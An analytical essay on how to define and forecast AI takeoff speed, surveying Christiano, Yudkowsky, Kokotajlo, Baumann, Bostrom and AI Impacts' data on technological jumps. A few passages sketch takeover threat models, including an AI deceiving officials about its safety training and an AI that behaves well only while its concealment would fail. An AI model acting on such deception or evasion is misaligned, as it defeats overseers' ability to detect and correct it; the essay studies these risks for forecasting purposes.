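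Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff as about a third. In his reply to the essay, Christiano raised it to 40 or 50%, but almost all of that came from scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast. He gave less than 10% to much more abrupt scenarios. A forecaster can move from "probably slow" to "could go either way" without expecting a very different future.

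Christiano thought the biggest question was how much revenue AGI systems would earn before they became transformative. He considered a slow takeoff very likely if they earned tens of trillions of dollars a year. If they earned tens or hundreds of billions, he thought the result would depend heavily on how one values speculative investment in AI.

AI revenue can also shift the odds between slow and fast takeoff earlier. Suppose the fast view predicts that annual AI revenue before takeoff will peak between $10 million and $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely to contain the peak, while the slow view predicts that revenue will pass the whole range. Once revenue reaches $1 billion, two of the six steps are ruled out and the evidence favours the slow view by 3 to 2. At $100 billion, four are ruled out and the evidence favours the slow view by 3 to 1.

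People who think AGI will require quite different algorithms can fairly object that their view is about what happens after someone finds those algorithms, so language models earning billions first wouldn't count against it. But they do have to believe that existing kinds of AI won't transform the economy before AGI arrives, so revenue in the trillions would be evidence against their view.

### Baumann's measure: AI's share of the economy

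A takeoff could also be defined by AI's share of economic activity instead of total output. In *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, Baumann proposes measuring how long autonomous AI systems take to go from contributing 10% of world economic activity to contributing 90%. He chose this measure partly to avoid having to date the arrival of "human-level" AI. He would also compare the time from 10% to 50% with the time from 50% to 90% to see whether the transition is speeding up.

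In the model that adds AI output to human output, AI's share of the total rises from 10% to 90% as its output grows 81-fold relative to human output. That takes 6.3 years if AI output doubles every year, 4.8 years if it multiplies by 2.5, 4 years if it triples and 3.2 years if it quadruples. Under Christiano's test, growth rates in this range can count as "no takeoff", "slow" or "fast". Baumann's measure changes gradually, so a small change in the forecast can't completely change the result.

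Baumann also distinguishes three kinds of time:

- Physical time is what a clock measures.
- Economic time counts growth. The economy currently doubles about every 20 years, so a transition during which it quadruples takes 40 years of economic time, however short it is by the clock.
- Political time counts social change. Ten years of political time bring ten times as much change in the relative power of people, institutions and values as an average year does now.

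In the tripling case, total output grows ninefold while AI's share rises from 10% to 90%. That is a little over three doublings, or about 63 years of economic time in 4 years of physical time. Baumann thought a takeoff could well be fast in physical time but slow in economic or political time. His example is a world that already runs perhaps 20 times faster because of whole brain emulation, a technology that Robin Hanson expects to make the economy double within months. Economic time is less useful for judging whether institutions can respond, and it doesn't work if growth is zero or negative.

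Measuring the share is the harder problem. Baumann excludes ordinary software and counts only AI that makes its own decisions in some relevant sense, but many systems will be hard to classify. Suppose a hospital uses AI to diagnose patients, and a doctor approves each diagnosis in ten seconds. It seems wrong to credit all the value to either the doctor or the AI, and there is no agreed way to divide it. Baumann thinks people can make such judgements reasonably well by intuition. That may be enough to tell 10% from 90%, but two statisticians could easily disagree by several years about when the share passed 10%.

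Prices further complicate measuring AI's share of the economy. If many companies offer equally good AI, competition may push its price close to the cost of running it, so AI firms' revenue can stay small while AI does a great deal of the work. AI could also reach a large share mostly by doing new tasks that people never did, without displacing many workers. If AI is capable of most work but nobody deploys it, Baumann suggests counting the share it could take over. That measure is close to Davidson's percentage of automatable tasks and has the same estimation difficulties.

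### Growth and the loss of human influence

*Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, by Kokotajlo, argues that world output is a poor guide to what people preparing for AI should care about, which is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two might require different capabilities and might take different amounts of time to occur once those capabilities exist. Kokotajlo thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that they will happen at about the same time.

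He gives several ways the point of no return could come first. Persuading a government may be easier than automating its country's factories. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but cheap if it is guiding a political faction. A takeover may also take less time than an industrial boom; Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years. An AI with harmful goals may only have to convince officials that its safety training worked and that the people asking for more safeguards are paranoid.

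Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World output still seemed to be on its ancient trend and accelerated noticeably only around 1850. Many peoples therefore decisively lost influence more than a century before the growth. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy, which shows that loss of influence can come before faster growth but gives little idea of how likely this is with AI.

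He would call a takeoff slower to the extent that five conditions hold in the period before the point of no return: smaller failures give warning, the important AI systems are diverse, many people are worried about the risk, progress is spread over many projects, and the world is already changing in strange ways. Two of his scenarios show how this definition can conflict with Christiano's:

- AI companies make large profits, the public is alarmed and there have been plenty of warnings, but new technology takes years to spread through the economy. AI systems take control before it does, and growth then leaps from 3% to 300% a year. This is slow by Kokotajlo's conditions and fast by Christiano's test.
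- A government takes over its country's main computing centres and builds an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI soon outmanoeuvres everyone who might stop it. It is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This is fast by Kokotajlo's conditions and slow by Christiano's test.

One argument for using output is that people can measure it, whereas they could easily disagree about whether five loosely defined conditions have been met. Kokotajlo answers that it's better to work on making the right definition precise than to use a precise definition of the wrong thing. Another objection is that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to take over, so at least some extra growth should come before a takeover. He replies that noticeably faster growth might require AI to automate, say, 30% of human tasks, and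 that those tasks could already include enough for a takeover.

Kokotajlo acknowledges that growth might still accelerate before people lose control. His argument is strongest against using growth as an alarm, because ordinary growth figures don't show that there is still time. It is weaker against Christiano's test as a description of how the economy changed. But the scenario with the $10,000-an-hour AGI is a serious problem for using the test in planning, since calling the takeoff "slow" would reassure people who had already lost control.

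### Growth that stays on trend until the end

Yudkowsky expects economic output to stay on trend until an AI becomes capable enough to bypass human institutions. He thinks the main obstacles to growth are regulation and slow adoption, which better technology doesn't remove. He argued that people can already design a vaccine in a day but need years to get permission to sell it. In his view, building houses and opening borders would also raise output enormously, but governments prevent both. An AI company might have the technology for a true self-driving car, but the world could end before the company gets approval to sell it.

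Christiano answered that much of the economy has room to grow without such permissions. He listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines, computers and everything else that goes into data centres. Some governments might refuse to let anyone build these things, but he thought it unlikely that all would. Yudkowsky replied that the regulators of developed countries copy one another's mistakes almost exactly.

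They also disagreed about delays in deploying AI. Christiano expects these to shrink gradually, with early AI slow to deploy, very powerful AI fast, and the AI in between taking an intermediate time. Yudkowsky objects that the AI in between may be superseded before it has much effect on output. If it takes three years to spread through the economy but its developers need only one year to get from there to superintelligence, output will hardly change before superintelligence arrives. If it spreads in one year and superintelligence takes three, Christiano's four-year doubling becomes much more plausible. The dispute therefore depends partly on how fast AI improves and partly on how fast firms and governments adopt it. In the terms of the *Takeoff speeds report*, Christiano's test classifies the impact takeoff, and the capabilities takeoff needs a separate measure.

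Official statistics add delays and distortions. Annual figures appear only after the year has ended. General-purpose technologies such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo required costly reorganisation, which can slow measured growth before it speeds up.

Even accurate statistics can hide a huge advance if it affects only part of the economy. Suppose people spend half their money on goods that AI makes ten times cheaper and the other half on goods whose prices don't change. If they keep buying the two kinds of goods in the same relative quantities, the same income now buys 1.8 times as much. If AI had made the first kind 10,000 times cheaper, that income would buy only 2.0 times as much.

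Kokotajlo considers the market value of the leading AI projects a significantly better proxy than world output. Investors can react to a new system within hours, long before it changes what the economy produces. But prices also rise on expectations that turn out to be wrong, and a high valuation doesn't necessarily mean much has changed outside the stock market. Yudkowsky pointed out that Tesla and Bitcoin had soared in value without much effect on housing or steel production.

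## Classifying by smoothness and by the lead of one project

Smooth growth in AI output can count as either slow or fast under Christiano's test, so smoothness is a separate criterion. Many people who speak of a "slow" or "soft" takeoff mean a smooth one. Others care less about smoothness than about whether one project pulls away from the rest of the world or many projects advance together.

### Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress

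A continuous takeoff has no large jumps above the earlier trend. To measure a jump, AI Impacts, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), converts it into time, namely the number of years by which a new result beat its expected date. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the calculation:

1. Fit a straight line or an exponential to the earlier records and find the average progress per year.
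2. Work out how many years the latest advance would have taken at that rate.
3. Subtract the years that have actually passed since the last record.

The group calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new result fell well outside it.

Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, are a simple example. The highest such temperature on record rose from 35 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1986 to 93 kelvin in 1987, with a new ceramic. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record had previously been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. At that rate, the 58-kelvin increase would have taken about 141 years. It took one year, so the jump was equivalent to 140 years of extra progress.

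The result depends heavily on the baseline. From 1986 onwards the record rose by an average of 5.7 kelvin a year, and at that rate 58 kelvin is only about 10 years of progress. But nobody in 1987 could have known the new rate, so the earlier rate is the right baseline for measuring how surprising the ceramic was.

For an exponential trend, the calculation uses growth factors. The table shows the size of the jump if a technology improves tenfold in one year.

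| Earlier trend | Years of earlier progress in a tenfold step | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 231 | 230 years |
| Doubling every 3 years | 10 | 9 years |
| Doubling every year | 3.3 | 2.3 years |
| Tenfold every year | 1 | None |

This makes it very hard for a fast-moving field to register a large jump. A technology that already improves tenfold a year would have to improve a hundred billion times in a single year to register a 10-year jump, and AI could presumably change the world with a much smaller step. Christiano has suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task falls. A jump is then measured as a ratio rather than in years. For example, a new method might need a tenth of the computing power.

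### How often technologies have jumped

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts wanted a baseline for AI, so they looked for jumps in the history of other technologies. They collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, partly by offering a bounty, and pursued those that looked promising and had usable data. The result was 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the firing rate of guns. AI Impacts gives these totals:

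| Kind of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| At least 10 years and robust | 20 | 16 |
| At least 100 years and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last row, since one event can break several records. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes them: the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile and the superconductor of 1987. Nuclear weapons made one of the largest jumps. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons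 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the old rate.

About a third of the trends had a large robust jump, but this is an upper bound for technology in general, because the group deliberately looked where it expected jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate review of 50 technologies, gives a rough guess that about 4 of them would show one, and even this may be too high. The study's only two AI trends, image recognition and chess, had no 10-year jumps. Two trends are far too few to conclude that AI is unusually smooth, and the lenient yardstick makes a 10-year jump in AI hard to achieve anyway.

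Jumps also tend to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

### Why smooth does not mean slow

If AI capability doubles every week, it grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks. Extrapolating the weekly doubling would predict every result along the way, so the growth has no jumps. But a ten-week takeoff is still fast in the everyday sense.

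A commenter on LessWrong gives a more detailed case. Suppose that training larger models is enough to reach superintelligence, and that the first AI able to transform the world takes 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> calculations to train, while superintelligence takes 10<sup>34</sup>. Superintelligence then takes a little over three times as many calculations, so developers might get from one to the other in a year. That takeoff is smooth and short, even if it doesn't begin for decades.

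*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time, though its author, Raemon, long assumed that "slow takeoff" meant one that took more. Part of the confusion arose because people conflated two of Christiano's forecasts. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* recalls that Christiano expected takeoff to be both smooth and fairly late.

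Besides "smooth" and "sharp", which Raemon preferred, the discussion produced a long list of replacements:

- "Continuous" and "discontinuous" are accurate, but Raemon doubted that people would stick to words with so many syllables.
- "Long-duration" and "short-duration" appeal to people who mainly want to know how long the world will have between the first transformative AI and superintelligence.
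- "Predictable" and "unpredictable" describe something else again, because progress can be free of jumps and still speed up or slow down in ways that nobody foresaw.
- "Days-long", "months-long" and "years-long" put the unit of time into the name.

One commenter objected to any pair of opposite terms, because "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. Stating the unit solves much of this problem for duration but doesn't describe the shape of the curve. "Smooth" and "sharp" are therefore still useful, as long as nobody takes "smooth" to mean that there will be extra time.

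### The choice of metric and observer

Whether progress looks smooth also depends on what people measure. Ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across without stopping. They travelled at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, a jump equal to about 350 years of progress at the previous rate. Aeroplanes had been improving in speed and range for sixteen years, but this didn't affect the record until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour, so with enough range it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

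The same thing could happen with AI. If a company can't leave an AI to run its research unsupervised until it makes fewer than one serious mistake a month, the AI's reliability may improve gradually for years, while the amount of unsupervised research goes from nothing to a great deal within weeks. People may be able to predict such jumps. Grace thinks observers could have predicted the jump from intercontinental missiles by noticing that rockets were gaining speed more quickly than aeroplanes.

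A small change in the metric can remove a jump. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend for sending a 140-character message, but it was so slow that a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

Whether progress counts as smooth also depends on the shape of the expected trend. The *Great Eastern*, a ship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the size of warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that keeps steepening until it becomes vertical, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Recursive self-improvement could follow a similar curve, in which case takeoff would look sharp to someone who expected exponential progress but smooth to someone who expected the hyperbola.

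The public sees a laboratory's progress only when it releases a model, so steady progress can look sudden from outside. Suppose a company improves its best model by 10% every month and releases a new version once a year. The public sees capability roughly triple overnight, while the staff see it grow gradually. By AI Impacts' method this isn't a jump, because the new version adds a year's worth of progress a year after the last release.

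If AI starts doing much of the company's research and monthly improvement rises to 50%, the next annual release will be about 130 times as capable as the last. At the pace the public is used to, that much progress would have taken more than four years, so it arrives more than three years early. People inside the company see much larger monthly gains than before, but no single 130-fold step. *Jolting Technologies* (2025) offers a way to look for such changes. It treats capability as a function of time and tracks the rate of improvement and the acceleration of that rate, without assuming that the acceleration is smooth.

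The company's view is the better guide for forecasting what AI can do, but the public's view matters more for judging whether governments will have any warning. Anyone who classifies a takeoff as "smooth" should therefore state whose view they are using, as well as which metric.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on smooth progress

Much of the 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano concerned smoothness. Christiano argued that self-improving AI would also have cruder predecessors. If one AI can improve itself to superintelligence in a day, then years earlier there was one that could do it in a month, and that one would have reached superintelligence first. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, perhaps when it took a year to double in capability, and saw no reason for this to happen only once it could double in ten seconds.

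Christiano also argued that large jumps are easy only where few people have been trying. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, looked like a leap because most earlier Go programs were written by individuals, and then a large company put a team on the problem. He expected the industry to have invested trillions of dollars in AI research by the time AGI was close, so it would already have found the easy gains and left little for a newcomer to find.

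Evidence from past technologies gives Christiano's argument some support. AI Impacts found 73 jumps of at least 10 years in 16 trends for product features, such as the size of ships. It found only 2 jumps, neither of them large, in 6 trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job. Christiano's argument predicts this difference, since people presumably work harder on a product's main purpose than on its incidental features. But 6 trends are a small sample, and Grace lists the effect of effort on jumps as an open question.

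Yudkowsky accepted that one can always find something continuous by looking closely enough, but he denied that smooth improvements in technology produce smooth effects. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology" but far less than 10% of the human impact on the world. Christiano replied that evolution didn't select apes for usefulness, whereas engineers will try to make AI useful at every stage. Yudkowsky answered that the human case still shows that a small change in design can produce an enormous range of abilities at once. That seems right, but it leaves open how much useful but less general AI people will build before they find such a change.

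Yudkowsky's other favourite example was a nuclear reactor. In a chain reaction, each neutron produces some average number of neutrons in the next generation. If that number is 0.999, the neutrons dwindle to about 1/22,000 of their original number after 10,000 generations. If it is 1.001, they multiply about 22,000-fold over the same period. Yudkowsky noted that an almost-critical reactor preceded the first critical one by only about an hour. He thinks AI that improves itself may cross a similar threshold, after which its gains build on one another instead of dying away.

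The example is good evidence that a small cause can have a huge effect, but weaker evidence that the effect must be sudden. At a multiplication factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons takes almost 700 generations to double, which is fast in a reactor only because each generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. People would have a long time to notice that they had passed the threshold if each generation of AI requires months of experiments and training, but not if an AI can rewrite itself in an hour. The disagreement depends partly on how long one round of self-improvement takes.

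An AI's behaviour can also change abruptly even if its abilities improve gradually. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that wants to act against its developers and can hide 95% of what it does. It would behave well because it would expect to be caught, but a slightly better AI that could hide everything would act against them. The developers might measure steady improvement in all the relevant skills and see no misbehaviour until it was too late.

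Yudkowsky replied to Christiano's argument from investment that people often fund work close to the right idea but miss the idea itself. Most spending on transport wasn't going to projects like the Wright brothers', and the first nuclear reactor was outside the main line of military research. While DeepMind built AlphaGo, other companies spent billions on better software, but no comparable team was attempting the same thing. A trillion-dollar AI industry could likewise overlook the approach that leads to AGI until a small group tries it. This is probably his best reply because it doesn't assume anything unusual about intelligence, though it does assume that a large and profitable industry would still be overlooking something important.

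Christiano and Yudkowsky couldn't agree on a bet about economic growth, but they later bet on whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at more than 16%. Yudkowsky won. Since he had thought the result at least twice as likely, it should shift the odds between their views by about a factor of two in Yudkowsky's favor, if the forecasts followed from those views.

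The result provides little evidence about jumps, however. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved the same 5 of the 6 problems, just enough for gold. Those 5 were no harder than problems that AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Progress had been faster than Christiano expected, but the medal didn't require a sudden jump.

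### One project or many

If Yudkowsky is right that an industry can overlook the crucial idea, whoever finds it may have it alone for a while. He and Hanson had already argued in 2008 about whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could: an AI that passed the threshold for improving itself would put each gain into the next one, and could soon be far beyond anything its competitors had. Hanson expected progress to consist of many separate improvements, which projects would buy, copy and learn from one another, so that the world would advance more or less together. (Some of their debate was about whole brain emulation.)

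The central disagreement is about how closely the leading AI stays connected to everyone else. A commenter on Raemon's essay lists the connections Hanson had in mind: people can learn from what an AI teaches them, study how it works inside, use it as a tool, and share their findings with others. If these connections are strong, even a takeoff that takes little calendar time may not leave the rest of the world far behind. The leader's progress can look like an explosion from outside, even when it is smooth, if the connections are weak. Another commenter thought that whether a takeoff is concentrated or distributed is a more concrete question than whether it is smooth or sharp, and closer to why people worry about speed.

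Yudkowsky thinks that events since 2008 have gone against Hanson. He says that before DeepMind built AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, nobody else had anything 90% as good. The 2025 mathematical olympiad is evidence for Hanson's view, since two companies' AI systems solved the same problems. Neither case is strong evidence about takeoff, because a laboratory can lead on one scientific problem without being able to turn that lead into faster progress at everything else, which is what Yudkowsky's scenario requires.

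One competitor can pull ahead even when competition is heavy and progress is steady. Christiano thought this would be hard, but possible, in an industry that invests hundreds of billions of dollars. Yudkowsky gave the example of computer chips. Many firms had invested billions in them and progress had been fairly regular, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was ahead of its competitors, as Intel had been before it.

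Kokotajlo goes further and argues that a soft takeoff can still give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. He argues that the leader doesn't need a sudden jump, because a constant head start, like the country's six-month lead in Cotra's example, becomes a wider gap in technology when everyone's progress speeds up.

Suppose two projects follow the same smooth curve, with one six months behind. The middle column below shows how much more capable the leader is if the delay stays at six months. The last column shows what happens if the follower instead stays within half a doubling of the leader.

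| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage if the delay stays at 6 months | Follower's delay if it stays half a doubling behind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 6 months |
| 3 months | 4 times | 1.5 months |
| 1 month | 64 times | 2 weeks |

Kokotajlo's conclusion depends on which column is more accurate. The delay may stay at six months if the follower needs that long to build data centres, or if the leader stops publishing its research and keeps its best models to itself. It will shrink if the follower can speed up its own work by stealing the leader's model, hiring its staff or buying access to its AI. The delay therefore depends heavily on how tightly the leader restricts access to its research and models.

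A large capability gap isn't necessarily decisive. Being 64 times as capable at designing software may not help much against a country with nuclear missiles, at least until the leading project has time to build something that can stop them. But a smooth takeoff can still leave one project far ahead, so people who feel safer with a soft takeoff because no single company or government could dominate it need a separate reason to believe that rivals will keep up.

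The two criteria therefore give four kinds of takeoff. Vinge's 1998 forecast fits the table below least well, because he called the takeoff "very hard" without saying whether he expected an actual jump or only a very steep climb. Steven Byrnes's scenario for brain-like AGI would go in the same cell as Yudkowsky's.

| | Many projects advance together | One project pulls away |
|---|---|---|
| **Smooth** | Christiano: AI becomes steadily more useful, and a large, competitive industry develops it | Kokotajlo: the leader keeps its head start while progress speeds up, until the gap is decisive |
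| **Abrupt** | Vinge: a very hard takeoff through large numbers of small networked devices | Yudkowsky: one AI passes the threshold for improving itself and outgrows the rest of the world |

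## Predicting the class from what drives improvement

The criteria so far classify a takeoff from a description of its course. To predict whether a takeoff will be slow or fast, a forecaster has to work out its course from the causes: how much effort goes into improving AI, who or what supplies that effort, and how quickly the work gets harder.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom puts these causes into one equation in *Superintelligence*:

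Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines apply to making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate at which intelligence grows equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Doubling the effort therefore doubles the rate if recalcitrance stays the same, but leaves it unchanged if recalcitrance also doubles. This equation is true by definition, so using it to predict the speed of a takeoff requires assumptions about how the two quantities will change.

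Bostrom expected optimization power to rise in two stages. When AI reached human level, its new abilities would attract interest and investment, and later the AI would do most of the work of improving itself. He thought this increase alone could produce a fast or moderate takeoff. He also thought recalcitrance was likely to fall. Developers might find one last key insight when everything else was ready, or a method that is easy to improve might overtake one that is hard to improve.

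Suppose a company has a hand-written translation program that improves by 2% a year and a learning system that is still worse but improves by 50% a year. Customers get whichever translation is better, so they see 2% annual progress until the learning system catches up and 50% afterwards. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* objected that such cases show how people can mistake low recalcitrance for high, but give no reason to expect recalcitrance to be low. The last-insight argument does give a reason, but the commenter thought such insights rarely matter on a large scale and could be claimed for any project.

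Grace, who wrote the summary, set out Bostrom's argument in ten steps and did not think it held up. The argument requires effort to grow faster than difficulty both from human level to the point where the AI drives its own progress, and from there to superintelligence. She asked how large the increase in effort would be, since many projects attract more money and staff every year without explosive progress.

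More effort may also produce less progress than Bostrom's argument needs. Grace looked at renewable energy, where government funding in rich countries rose steeply around 1980 after an oil crisis. The measures of technical progress she found responded surprisingly little, and some were almost straight lines. This is weak evidence, because she had not looked into the reasons and research can take years to produce results. But it suggests that forecasters shouldn't assume ten times the money brings ten times the progress.

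### The crossover

Bostrom's crossover is the point where a system becomes the main source of its own improvement. A better AI helps its developers a little before that point, but afterwards each improvement is used mainly to produce the next one.

*Superintelligence 6* shows that early feedback can be weak. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. The same 10% gain would give a much larger boost to a company whose products helped with nearly everything its employees did. Grace found it hard to imagine Google being such a company, and harder to imagine it of most other projects.

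AI companies are closer to this than a search company was in 2014, because their product can do their own kind of work. But even when an AI does most of the work, people can still limit the pace. If the AI does 90% of a research project instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the project goes ten times as fast. Making the AI better at the tasks it already does would not speed the project up further, so the AI would have to take over some of the remaining 10%.

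The location of the crossover determines which arguments matter for classifying a takeoff. If it is just above human level, most of the takeoff happens under recursive self-improvement, and the forecast depends on how strong that process is. Most of the progress has to come from money, staff and outside technology if the crossover is far above human level. A project can also grow very quickly without reaching the crossover, by buying or copying most of what it needs from a world that is also improving.

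### Hardware and content overhangs

An overhang is a stock of something useful that AI hasn't yet exploited. Bostrom discussed two kinds, hardware and content. In a hardware overhang, the stock is computing power, so the owners of the first human-level AI can make it faster or run many more copies just by buying or renting machines. In a content overhang, the stock is human writing, and an AI that learns to read with understanding could quickly go through the internet and learn far more than any person knows.

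Grace objects in the comments to *Superintelligence 6* that both stocks are one-off and that developers have probably used them up before AI reaches human level. It would be odd if an AI that could read extremely fast reached human level without having already read most of the internet. Likewise, if extra hardware is cheap and useful, a project would presumably have been using a lot of it already.

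One commenter replied that AI below a certain level may be unable to use the stock. If weaker systems can't really read, the library stays unused until one can. The commenter admits that the sudden ability to read would then need explaining. A human-level AI might also earn or steal money for hardware that its developers could not have afforded. That would matter much more to nine people in a basement than to a government programme that had already bought all the machines it wanted.

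Grace's view on content has held up for large language models, whose developers trained them on much of the public web long before anyone could call them generally human-level. The picture for hardware is less clear. A leading company already uses enormous amounts of hardware, but the machines that train a model can afterwards run a great many copies of it, so some overhang seems likely even without more chips.

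### Benthall's case that difficulty limits the explosion

Once the easy stocks are used up, the speed of takeoff depends largely on whether recalcitrance rises as a system gets more intelligent. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argued that it may well rise, because a system looking for ways to improve itself will probably make the easiest improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one.

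He compares two cases mathematically. In both, outside researchers contribute a constant amount of optimization power, and the system contributes an amount proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel, and intelligence eventually grows by about the same amount in each period.

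The table uses invented numbers. Outside researchers supply 4 units of optimization power and the system supplies a number of units equal to its intelligence, so the crossover comes at an intelligence of 4. Recalcitrance starts at 10 in both columns, and in the last column it rises by one for every unit of intelligence gained.

| Intelligence | Monthly gain if recalcitrance stays at 10 | Monthly gain if recalcitrance rises |
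|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 10.4 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 100.4 | 0.995 |

Growing from 1 to 1,000 takes 53 months in the first case and about 85 years in the second. The system passes the crossover in both cases, so passing it doesn't guarantee an explosion.

Benthall wrote that Bostrom doesn't mention the possibility of recalcitrance rising with intelligence. That seems too strong, since Bostrom expected diminishing returns on several routes, including, eventually, brain emulation. But the criticism is fair for AI software, because Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff depends on recalcitrance not rising much after the crossover, and he had little evidence about that. Benthall's linear growth is just as much an assumption. If recalcitrance rose only with the square root of intelligence, growth would be slower than exponential but would still accelerate.

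He then tried to show that difficulty really does rise, using prediction as a test case because almost every other skill depends on it. His ideal predictor follows Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here P(H) is the "prior", the probability the system gave the hypothesis before it saw the data. P(D|H) is how likely the data would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(D) is how likely the data are overall. According to Benthall, such a system can get better in four ways:

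- It can calculate the rule more accurately, but never more accurately than perfectly.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start with a better prior. By definition, though, the prior is what the system believes independently of data, so it has no intelligent way of choosing a better one.
- It can get better data, for which there is no obvious limit. But it has to get them from the world, and thinking harder doesn't supply them.

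An AI that only rewrites its own code must eventually stall. To keep improving, it needs hardware and data, and if these get harder to find, recalcitrance rises.

The problem with this argument is that it only says the limits apply "eventually". A perfect calculation is an upper limit, and exact Bayesian calculation takes so much computing power for realistic problems that practical systems may be many orders of magnitude away from it. An AI could far exceed human ability before reaching that limit. The point about priors is also weaker for real AI research than for the ideal predictor, because engineers change a model's design, test it on data and keep what works. Benthall rightly called his argument "not a decisive argument" against an explosion. He concluded that people worried about AI would do better to focus on policy on data access and storage, but that follows only if the limits are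 close.

### A model that gives durations

Neither Bostrom's equation nor Benthall's version gives a duration for a real takeoff, because nobody has a unit of intelligence to put into them. Software efficiency is easier to measure. Let A be the level of AI software, defined so that A doubles when developers can get the same performance from half the computing power. A simple model then says:

Proportional growth rate of A = k × R<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

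- R is research effort, such as the number of researchers of a given ability.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5, it takes four times as many, since researchers duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way.
- β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. At β = 0, they don't get harder. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given effort can produce.
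- k is a constant that sets the initial pace.

R<sup>λ</sup> corresponds to optimization power and A<sup>β</sup> to recalcitrance, but the model describes percentage growth rather than the absolute growth in Bostrom's equation.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, R is proportional to A, because doubling software efficiency lets the same machines run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>, and each doubling takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the last. Doublings therefore get faster only if λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra researchers outweigh the extra difficulty. Ehn's computers are the case where λ = 1 and β = 0.

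If the first doubling takes 4 months, the model gives these results:

| λ − β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Total for 10 doublings | Total for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.2 months | 0.6 months | 19 months | 21 months |
| 0 | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| −0.3 | 4.9 months | 26 months | 121 months | 1,090 months |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. If that is the distance from AGI to superintelligence, the first two takeoffs are moderate by Bostrom's thresholds, while the third lasts just over ten years and is borderline slow. All three start at the same pace, so an observer could not tell them apart after four months. The second doubling differs by less than two months between the fastest and slowest takeoffs.

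The numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows how many doublings separate AGI from superintelligence, or whether efficiency is the right thing to count. As the last column shows, if the distance is twenty doublings, the accelerating case takes only two months longer, but the decelerating case takes about 91 years. Forecasters therefore need a precise threshold for superintelligence only if they expect deceleration.

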